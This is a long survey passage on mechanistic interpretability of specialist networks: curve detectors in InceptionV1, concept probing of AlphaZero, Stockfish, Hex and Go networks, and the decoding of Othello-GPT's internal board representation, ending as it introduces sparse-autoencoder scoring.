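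The modular-addition work also drew on established mathematics. *The Discrete-Log Clock* examines a network trained on modular multiplication, which earlier studies had considered less interpretable because it seemed to use every frequency at once. That impression came from the way they analysed it. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 4 × 5 becomes 3⁴ × 3⁵ = 3⁹, which leaves a remainder of 6. Analysed in terms of exponents, the network was again doing addition on a circle. A specialist network may look unreadable only because nobody has found the right way to represent its problem, and most domains have much less theory than arithmetic to guide that search.

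### Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet categories, such as beagle, that no formula defines. Between 2020 and 2021, a team based mainly at OpenAI tried to explain it neuron by neuron in a series of articles known as the Circuits thread. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), reports that after thousands of hours of study, the researchers believed most neurons, or in some cases directions, were understandable.

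The researchers' strongest example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer, each responding to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. They offered seven kinds of evidence for this. When they adjusted an image to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the result was always a curve. The ImageNet photographs and artificial drawings that excited it most also contained curves. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the next one in the family began to respond.

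The other three arguments came from the connections. The incoming weights were laid out along a curve, and at each point the neuron responds to a short piece of line or curve at the right angle. Later neurons used the curve detectors in sensible ways, for instance to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the team built a replacement for the curve detectors by setting its weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared this artificial version with the original on drawn curves and found that it behaved much the same across a range of radii and orientations. Olah proposed this test for a whole network, and here a small part of one passed it.

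A longer study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), shows how much work it took to support a label like "curve detector". One of the researchers sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. Strong responses were nearly always to curves, but strong responses are rare. When the researchers weighted images by the size of the response, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. They attributed much of the rest to faint curves that the labeller had missed. They also found that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the neuron's response by several standard deviations. Although the team could read a curve-detecting algorithm from the larger weights, *Zoom In* mentions many smaller ones whose role they didn't understand.

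### Where the account of InceptionV1 stopped

*Zoom In* also describes a car detector in a middle layer. It responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, a rule a person might also give for recognising a car. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it would work as long as cars and dogs didn't appear together. They also found a polysemantic neuron, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and described such neurons as a major challenge for their programme.

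InceptionV1's architecture made related features easier to find. Some of its layers consist of parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found that related features tend to gather in the same branch. According to *Distill*, an item about the article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, all 30 curve-related features in one layer were in one of its four branches. An older image classifier, AlexNet, had shown a similar split, with black-and-white edge filters in one branch and colour detectors in the other. Whether InceptionV1's later layers were also organised this way remained an open question until *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reported examples from five of the middle layers. Knowing which branch contains a group of features helps a researcher find them,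 but reveals little about what they compute.

The team acknowledged that "we've only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model." The first five layers, which they surveyed most systematically, contain 1,056 neurons, counting each neuron once rather than once per image position. The twelve main layers together have about 5,800, so the survey reached less than a fifth of them. Sorting a neuron into a group is also far less thorough than studying it with seven kinds of evidence.

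The labour was a serious obstacle. The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. Even at one month for every ten neurons, 5,800 neurons would take nearly fifty years. *Curve Detectors* responds that researchers can usually see a family's main function at a glance and need the months only for detail. That is probably fair for someone who wants to know roughly what a network does, but it helps much less with an audit, since a flaw could easily be in the detail.

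The early layers were also the easiest to explain, because researchers can trace a few steps of computation back to the pixels. Drawn curves make good test images, but objects such as coffee cups are harder to vary systematically. One neuron in the layer after the ten curve detectors looked like another curve detector, except that it also responded at two unexpected angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. The team said that naming neurons at this depth takes judgement. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah later described "a lot of progress" on image networks of this type. But by 2021 he and others had moved on to language models, leaving most of InceptionV1 unexplained.

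### Returning with sparse autoencoders

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers. Sparse autoencoders search for directions in activation space instead of treating each neuron separately. The original team had noticed gaps in the range of orientations that the ten curve neurons covered. Gorton found additional curve features that filled several of these gaps. Each feature was spread across multiple neurons, so studying neurons one at a time would not have revealed it.

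One of the puzzling neurons responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover "double curve" feature. Gorton suspected the double curve feature was a fault of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. The double curve feature shrank and the two single ones grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher picks.

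Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without trying to measure how typical they are. But the curve detectors were the most carefully studied neurons in the network, and researchers had still missed some members of the family. Seven separate arguments supported the known detectors, but the arguments were about whether they were real and couldn't show that the set was complete.

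Superposition may also help explain why image classifiers are easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues connected such examples to superposition in their toy networks but hesitated to say how much it explains them in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the main cause. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed how robust the network was, and that training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that training for robustness changed superposition. This evidence is suggestive, since the change could be a side effect of the training. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features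 in Superposition* (2025) also connects adversarial examples to superposition.

### Is an image classifier a specialist?

InceptionV1 counts as a specialist if we judge it by its purpose, which is to assign a photograph one of a fixed set of labels.

The network has to represent a much broader range of things. Its 1,000 categories include about a hundred breeds of dog as well as cars and household objects, and photographs of these contain fur, wheels, backgrounds and three-dimensional shapes. The car feature hidden among its dog neurons is what one would expect of a broad network. Its early layers are hardly specialised. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in several other image networks, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects.

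The unfinished account of InceptionV1 is therefore weak evidence against the idea that truly narrow networks are easier to understand. A classifier trained only on chest X-rays would be a fairer test. The success with modular addition gives the idea little support, since that network was tiny as well as narrow. Chess and Go networks are a better test because their domain is as closed as arithmetic, but nobody knows a formula for the best move.

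## Do chess, Go and Hex engines represent the concepts that human players use?

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi, learned each game by playing against itself. It trained on no human games, so it would learn the ideas in chess books only because they help to win. The narrowness of chess helps researchers much more if the network represents concepts such as king safety and mate threats, because they can then start explaining it in terms that chess players already have. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts by training probes on the network's activations.

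AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result, and the search uses these to explore possible continuations. Together they play better than any human, but the study examined only the network, which has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations (256 per square of the board).

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

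McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. The bishop-pair function, for example, gives 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise. The team wrote 116 functions, for things like forks, pins and pawn structure, and took others from the chess engine Stockfish 8. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that this old version is useful because, until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula written by people, with separate terms for mobility, threats, king safety and so on. Version 8 was also AlphaZero's opponent in its evaluation matches.

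The researchers picked 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and trained each probe on between about 50,000 and 100,000 positions. For a concept with value $y_n$ in position $n$, where the layer's activations are $h_n$, the probe minimised

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(w\cdot h_n + c - y_n)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert_1 + |c|\right)$$

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small fraction of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also maps its output to between 0 and 1. The researchers scored each probe on new positions, where a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than a constant guess. They repeated this for every layer and for many copies of the network saved during its million training steps.

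A chess position determines the value of each of these concepts, so a network's layers can't add information about them. The layers can, however, put that information into a form that a simple probe can read. To see whether they made the concepts easier to read, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw input. The number of pieces on each side, for instance, was just as easy to read from the input, so finding it inside the network is weak evidence that the network learned to compute it. The researchers also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just any target.

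Many concepts became readable during training, most starting at around 32,000 steps. Stockfish's overall score for a position was almost unreadable at first but became easier to read after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the score's variation. A second training run gave very similar results.

In AlphaZero's network, probes detected checks and possible queen captures with increasing accuracy over the early layers. Their accuracy for mate threats, where the opponent could give checkmate next move, kept rising through the whole network, so the network looks at least a little way ahead without its search. Some other concepts, including Stockfish's general measure of threats, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder later. The network may use these concepts for an intermediate step and then discard them, or it may store them in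 a way that a linear probe can't read.

A few concepts were hardly readable anywhere, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. This may be because of the probes, since the board usually has more pawns than other pieces and a probe restricted to a few activations can't track them all. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example with queens. Suppose the network marks a queen in danger by activating a unit on the queen's square. A sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where players most often lose their queens, and so miss endangered queens elsewhere, even though the network has marked them.

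The researchers also examined the positions where the tenth-layer probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange to the end, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the capture. The researchers hadn't searched for a good example, as this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried.

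### How AlphaZero values the pieces

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. To see whether AlphaZero's network agrees, McGrath and colleagues predicted its estimate of the result, $v$, from nothing but the difference in the number of each kind of piece:

$$v \approx \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

Here $d_Q$ is the player's number of queens minus the opponent's, and likewise for the other pieces. The weights settled close to the textbook values after about 128,000 training steps. When the researchers used Stockfish's broader concepts instead, material began to matter at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at around 32,000.

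Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached similar conclusions from AlphaZero's games before seeing these results. He studied samples of 100 games between copies of the network from different stages of training. He thought that the copy from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This agreement is reassuring because Kramnik judged the moves and not the activations, but the regression also describes only the network's outputs. It shows that the network behaves as if a queen were worth about nine pawns, which it could do without storing a value for the queen anywhere.

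### When the concept is there but not needed

As with the trapped king, a high probe score doesn't prove that the network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged this. They added that chess concepts are so entangled that researchers often can't change one on the board without changing others. The team also had no principled way to choose the score, between 0 and 1, above which a concept counts as present.

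Since 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions. To measure whether a concept matters, Aðalsteinn Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson of Reykjavik University retrained this network six times in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), each time leaving out all positions with a particular feature, such as only one player having a pair of bishops. Each altered engine then played 9,000 games against the normal one.

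| Positions left out of training | Loss of playing strength (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The loss for the five pawns, which the researchers invented as a useless concept, was too small to distinguish from zero. Probes read the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well in the normal network, yet leaving the bishop pair out of training lost twice as many points as leaving out the knight pair. For the less important concepts, probes did about as well on the network trained without the concept as on the normal one. A network trained without positions where only one side has the knight pair can't learn what the pair is worth,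 but it still passes on the positions of the knights, and the probe can compute the rest from those.

The correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and a concept's importance was 0.69. It rose to 0.83 when Pálsson and Björnsson used the drop in accuracy between the normal and the altered network, and to 0.92 when the probe was a small neural network. These figures are rough because they come from only six concepts. The method also requires retraining the network for every concept, which is practical for Stockfish's small network but not for a large one.

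The better result for neural probes is hard to interpret, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a concept itself. Given the positions of all the pieces, it could find forks whether or not the network had ever done so. Researchers had mostly preferred linear probes for this reason. But Pálsson and Björnsson also showed that a simple probe can miss information that is present. They trained a separate network to compress a description of the board from 768 numbers into 32 and then restore it, which it did almost perfectly. The 32 numbers must therefore have encoded whether White had a queen, yet a linear probe became worse at reading this from them as training went on.

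### Testing concepts in play

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Players learn to recognise patterns such as the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, looked for nine concepts of this kind in an AlphaZero-style program that plays on a nine-by-nine board.

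Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random. To find out how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself, they also rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones, so a probe that scored 90% and 75% would have a selectivity of 15 points. Two patterns that occur along the edge of the board had low selectivity because a probe could identify them easily even on the rearranged boards.

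The researchers then tested whether the program could use the concepts. For each concept, they built 100 boards on which the opponent attacked the pattern and the program would lose unless it replied correctly. By the end of training, it could use all the patterns that help a player to connect. It did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. Probes also detected the dead-cell concepts less well than the others.

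This probably doesn't make the program less successful, because its training rewarded winning and a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided. But it shows that a strong specialist may have little use for an idea that is correct, provable and useful to people. Someone who tries to explain such a network with textbook concepts will find that some of them are missing from it.

The program began passing the tests before the probes began improving. Its search discovered how to use the patterns first, and the network learned them later by imitating the search. Examining the network alone can therefore miss abilities that the whole program already has.

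Lovering and colleagues didn't show that the program passes a test because of what the probe detects. Showing this would require changing the activations. They also acknowledge that in every test for helpful patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. A program that had learned only to block such chains could pass these tests without having nine separate concepts.

### Concepts that no program can define

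Programs cannot compute labels for many of the ideas that players care about, such as "sente" (roughly, the initiative) and good and bad shape in Go. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) instead took labels from the move-by-move comments that volunteers had written for a teaching website, using 9,524 games played on full-sized boards. They trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain each of 30 common Go terms and, for comparison, each of 60 ordinary words.

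Tomlin and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a position whose comment contains the word above one whose comment doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. "Pincer", an attack on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91. "Atari", a threat to capture, scored about 0.7, and "up" scored less than 0.6. Go terms averaged just under 0.7, compared with more than 0.95 for patterns such as walls and ladders that a program had identified on the board. Tomlin and colleagues attributed most of this gap to the comments, which often leave out what is obvious to both players and mention things that never happened in the game. Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words overall, but the ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 in one network and 0.89 in another, higher than most Go terms. A word can therefore score well because it is associated with certain kinds of position, even if the network has no matching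 concept.

One of the two networks had learned to imitate human moves and played at amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play and was much stronger. Their scores for the words had a correlation of 0.97, and the stronger network scored slightly higher on most words. This comparison gives no sign that human vocabulary fits a Go network less well as it gets stronger, though the two networks also differed in design and in the information they received about the game.

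Results from chess suggest that an engine's later layers may not represent the concepts human players use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used probes to test for human concepts in the network's layers, with labels from 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme, such as knight outposts or control of the centre. The best probes were about 80% to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network moves away from human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move. The fall in accuracy isn't enough to establish this, because a later layer may hold the same concept in a form that is harder to detect with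 a probe.

The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on all six, by 1 to 12 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that the network had memorised familiar patterns instead of learning the concepts, and it does play Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess. But the probes were also trained on ordinary positions, so part of the drop may have come from the probes relying on familiar patterns. A probe's score depends on the probe and the positions tested as well as the network, and 40 positions per concept is a small sample.

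### Better versions of familiar ideas

A low score may also mean that the network has improved on the concept. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared Stockfish's neural network with the handwritten formula it had replaced. Using 100,000 positions, they tried to predict the network's evaluations from a weighted sum of the formula's 13 terms. They write that this explained less than half of the variation, although the contributions they list for the separate terms add up to about 75%. By either figure, the old formula doesn't account for a good deal of what the network does.

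King safety stood out because it accounted for about 9% of the variation in the formula's evaluations but only 2% in the network's, and probes for it performed poorly. Yet when Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions where the two disagreed about who was clearly better, the network evaluated attacks on the king more accurately. The formula often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, even if the attack would achieve nothing. The network seems to assess king safety in its own way, and a probe for the formula's definition reveals almost nothing about it.

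Probes find only labelled concepts, so they would miss an idea that strong engines use and people lack. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method without labels, which broke each layer of AlphaZero's network into 36 recurring patterns of activation, 720 in all. Some made sense, such as one in the third layer that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. AlphaZero's network contains many human chess concepts, but this does not show that those concepts make up the whole network.

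### Counting the patterns in a Go position

Another approach without labels is to find which groups of stones affect a network's output. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained several networks to imitate a Go network, giving each only part of the board, to find out which stones work together with the latest move. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) aimed for a complete list of such groups. They studied the value network of KataGo, a free program that has beaten top human players. The value network estimates who will win.

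Their method removes stones and records how the estimate changes. Let $v(T)$ be White's advantage according to the network when only the stones in group $T$ remain. The effect that belongs to a group $S$ as a whole, its interaction, is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

For two stones A and B, the interaction is $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$. Suppose White's advantage is 0 without them, 0.2 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.0, the part of the advantage that exists only because both stones are there. Zhou and colleagues also allowed for groups in which any one of the stones is enough to produce the effect. The number of groups doubles with each additional stone, so they varied only ten stones in each position and left the others in place.

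Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible, so the network's judgement depended on relatively few groups of stones. However, most of the important groups contained many of the ten stones. A player can learn a pattern of three stones because it can recur in many games, but a pattern of eight particular stones is close to a description of one position. Even a short, accurate list of these larger patterns may therefore teach a person nothing about the next game.

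Zhou and colleagues thought that large groups of stones mattered partly because of their method. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, but removing stones at random often leaves far more of one colour, and the network's estimates level off in these lopsided positions. After they corrected for this, the large groups mattered less. They could also add a penalty that favoured small groups, but the result would then be simpler partly because of the penalty. Even with the correction, explaining the network's estimate for a single position usually took 100 to 250 interactions among just ten stones, which they considered too many to teach.

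They therefore looked for smaller combinations of stones that appeared in many interactions, and asked professional Go players to interpret them. Some made sense to the professionals, such as one in which a white stone added little because the stones around it already served its purpose. The professionals couldn't explain others. For example, in one position a group of three stones counted strongly in White's favour, while another group that shared two of those stones counted slightly more strongly in Black's.

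## How fully can a network's internal picture of a board be decoded?

AlphaZero's network receives the position as its input, so a probe that finds a knight on f3 in an early layer may only have found a copy of that input. A network that receives only a list of moves has to compute where the pieces are. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained such a network on the board game Othello and looked for a representation of the board inside it. A short program can compute the true board from the moves, so researchers can check the decoded board square by square.

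In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

### A board built from a list of moves

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its input represents each move as one of 60 symbols, without indicating that a board exists or that C4 is the square below B4. The researchers trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones, so it learned which moves are legal but not which are good.

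On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates that never fell below 20%, only slightly better than the roughly 27% they had on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error rate down to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

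To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or omitted move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. It averaged 0.06 errors on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can apply the altered board even in positions unlike anything in its training data.

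Li and colleagues used the same kind of edit to map which squares mattered for a predicted move. For the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. The team also trained a copy on championship games. Its maps were more complicated and included many squares that had no bearing on legality. Its internal board was also harder to decode, with an error rate of at least 9.4% for nonlinear probes. The two networks had the same size and domain, which suggests that a harder goal can make a network less readable without making it broader. But the championship copy learned from only about 112,000 games, and the shortage of data may explain much of the difference.

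### Mine and yours

Within a year, Neel Nanda, who also led the modular-addition study, and his coauthors Lee and Wattenberg overturned the conclusion that the representation was nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), they kept the same network but changed the labels. Their probes classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The table gives the best accuracy they report for any layer.

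| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see the difference, suppose the network stores a number $m$ for each occupied square, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. It also stores a number $t$, which is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is.

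| Disc | Player to move | $m$ | $t$ | $m \times t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The disc's colour is the product of the two numbers. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, $am + bt + c$, which would have to be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. But its values in the first two rows add up to $2c$, as do its values in the last two, so no choice of weights works. A probe with two hidden units can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(m+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t)$, which is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. A linear probe can still distinguish "mine" from "yours", because it can read $m$ directly.

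This also explains the 75% figure. A linear probe can easily tell whether a square is empty, and on average about 53% of squares are empty. A probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. The earlier interventions had worked almost as well even though the description behind them was wrong. They correctly showed that the network uses the information, but couldn't show how it was stored.

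The recoding makes sense in hindsight, because the rules are the same for both players and a network that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs to learn them only once. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers can project human preconceptions onto a network through the labels they choose.

Three labels for each of 64 squares give 192 directions, and for some time researchers treated these as a plain list. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the directions share a simpler structure. Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square $s$ and one vector $f_c$ for each possible content $c$ (mine, yours or empty). From the activations it computes a matrix $B$, and then it scores each combination:

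$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{T} B\, f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and only two per content, the probe reached 99% accuracy using 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. The researchers also recovered the old 192 directions from the new probe's parameters. Edits to $B$ changed the predicted moves as expected, even when they altered several squares at once. However, a version with separate vectors for rows and columns also reached nearly perfect accuracy and passed the same intervention test, so neither accuracy nor the intervention test can show which description is closer to how the network organises the board.

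### From moves to a board

A person would replay the game move by move, turning over discs along the way. Othello-GPT can't do this, as Nanda and colleagues point out, because each update would depend on the result of the previous one. A transformer completes only one step of such a chain per layer, so a 60-move game would need about 60 layers, and Othello-GPT has eight.

Researchers understand best how the network identifies empty squares. A played square never becomes empty again, so the network only needs to collect the moves so far. Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer does this, adding a vector to the activations for each past move that points in nearly the opposite direction to "empty". A probe could tell empty squares from filled ones with 77% accuracy before this step and 99% after it. Some parts of the attention mechanism draw only on the current player's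 past moves and others only on the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and "yours" coding.

Working out who owns a disc is much harder, since it may have flipped many times. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and Nanda and colleagues could read this from the activations with high accuracy. When they removed this signal for one disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. The match was imperfect, with 0.49 errors per position, compared with 1.69 without the edit. They had not explained the rest of the computation, but they called the signal a hint about how it works.

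One explanation is that the network uses a large number of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in the second layer. It activates when the latest move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is correct when the opponent has just trapped two discs between A4 and D4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4 before the move. If B4 already belonged to the opponent and C4 didn't, the move traps nothing along that row, and the neuron pushes C4 towards the wrong answer, which other neurons have to correct.

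A programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it to every square in every direction. This neuron works at only one place on the board, and the network needs other neurons to do the same job elsewhere. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls this kind of competence "fractured understanding", meaning that a network captures real regularities in its domain but spreads them over many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. The evidence for local rules doesn't exclude a more general procedure alongside them, though nobody has found one in Othello-GPT.

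### From the board to legal moves

Local rules are a practical way to find legal moves in Othello. A move is legal if at least one direction contains an unbroken line of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the end. Counting every length and direction, there are 960 such lines for the 60 playable squares, an average of 16 per square. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, enough to give every line its own neuron.

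To see how many neurons follow rules of this kind, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. Each question was about what was on a square, where the latest move was, or which discs that move had turned over. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%.

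The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the trees' outputs replaced the well-explained neurons. When those neurons were deleted instead, performance dropped sharply, especially for the sixth and seventh layers. The trees had therefore captured most of what these neurons contribute.

The other test was more specific and less successful. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two lines that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They deleted the neurons whose rules matched one line and checked the network's prediction when only that line, or only the other, made the move legal. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points when it depended on the matching line and by 3.1 points when it depended on the other. It fell below a hundredth of its original value in only 5.8% of cases with the matching line, compared with 1.5% with the other.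 The gap was wider away from the centre of the board, at 7.7% against 0.8%. The rules describe something the network uses, but it can usually still predict the moves without the neurons that supposedly carry out those rules, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms.

When Singh and colleagues deleted the directions for a square and trained a new linear probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. The gap therefore can't be due to a second copy of the board that a linear probe could read. The researchers suspect that groups of neurons carry out some of the computation together, which trees fitted to one neuron at a time would miss. Some neurons may also follow rules that need more than four questions. Even the 913 successes are partial, since a tree can pass the test and leave almost 30% of a neuron's variation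 unexplained.

Near the end of the game, the network seems to use a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the full board first became readable with the layer where the legal moves did. If the network always worked out the board first, the legal moves should never become readable in an earlier layer. From about move 30, they sometimes did, and this became more common as the game went on. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves about as reliably as before, so the network still uses it at this stage. The researchers proposed that several circuits predict legal moves in parallel.

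The network is also weakest late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The much lower error rate of 0.01% counts only the top prediction. Missed turns also cause errors, because the list of moves doesn't mark them and the network has to infer whose turn it is. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that the top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% of those that followed a missed turn.

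After four years of work on a network with one narrow task and fixed rules, researchers can decode its representation of the board almost perfectly, explain how it identifies empty squares, and describe nearly half of the neurons in one layer with simple rules. They can't yet replace the whole network with those rules, or use them to list the positions in which it will predict an illegal move. The network's size probably plays some part. Othello's rules fit into a short program, but a network with 25 million parameters has room to store many special cases. According to Singh and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board even in transformers with a single layer, though it was weaker than in deeper ones.

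### Scoring sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

All the probes so far needed labels. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no labels for it, and would more likely use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features without them. For most networks, nobody knows what a perfect dictionary would contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) got around this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* by using board games, where the position of every piece gives a list of features that a good dictionary might be expected to include.

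Researchers studied Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design. The chess network learned from 16 million human games in ordinary notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each network, the researchers trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on activations from the sixth layer. Some of the features the autoencoders learned corresponded to a piece on a particular square, such as a knight on f3. Others were more general, such as one that activated when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board.

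Karvonen and colleagues scored the dictionaries against 768 properties in chess (each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares) and 128 in Othello. Both of their measures use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of an entry's activations that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the property's occurrences that it detects:

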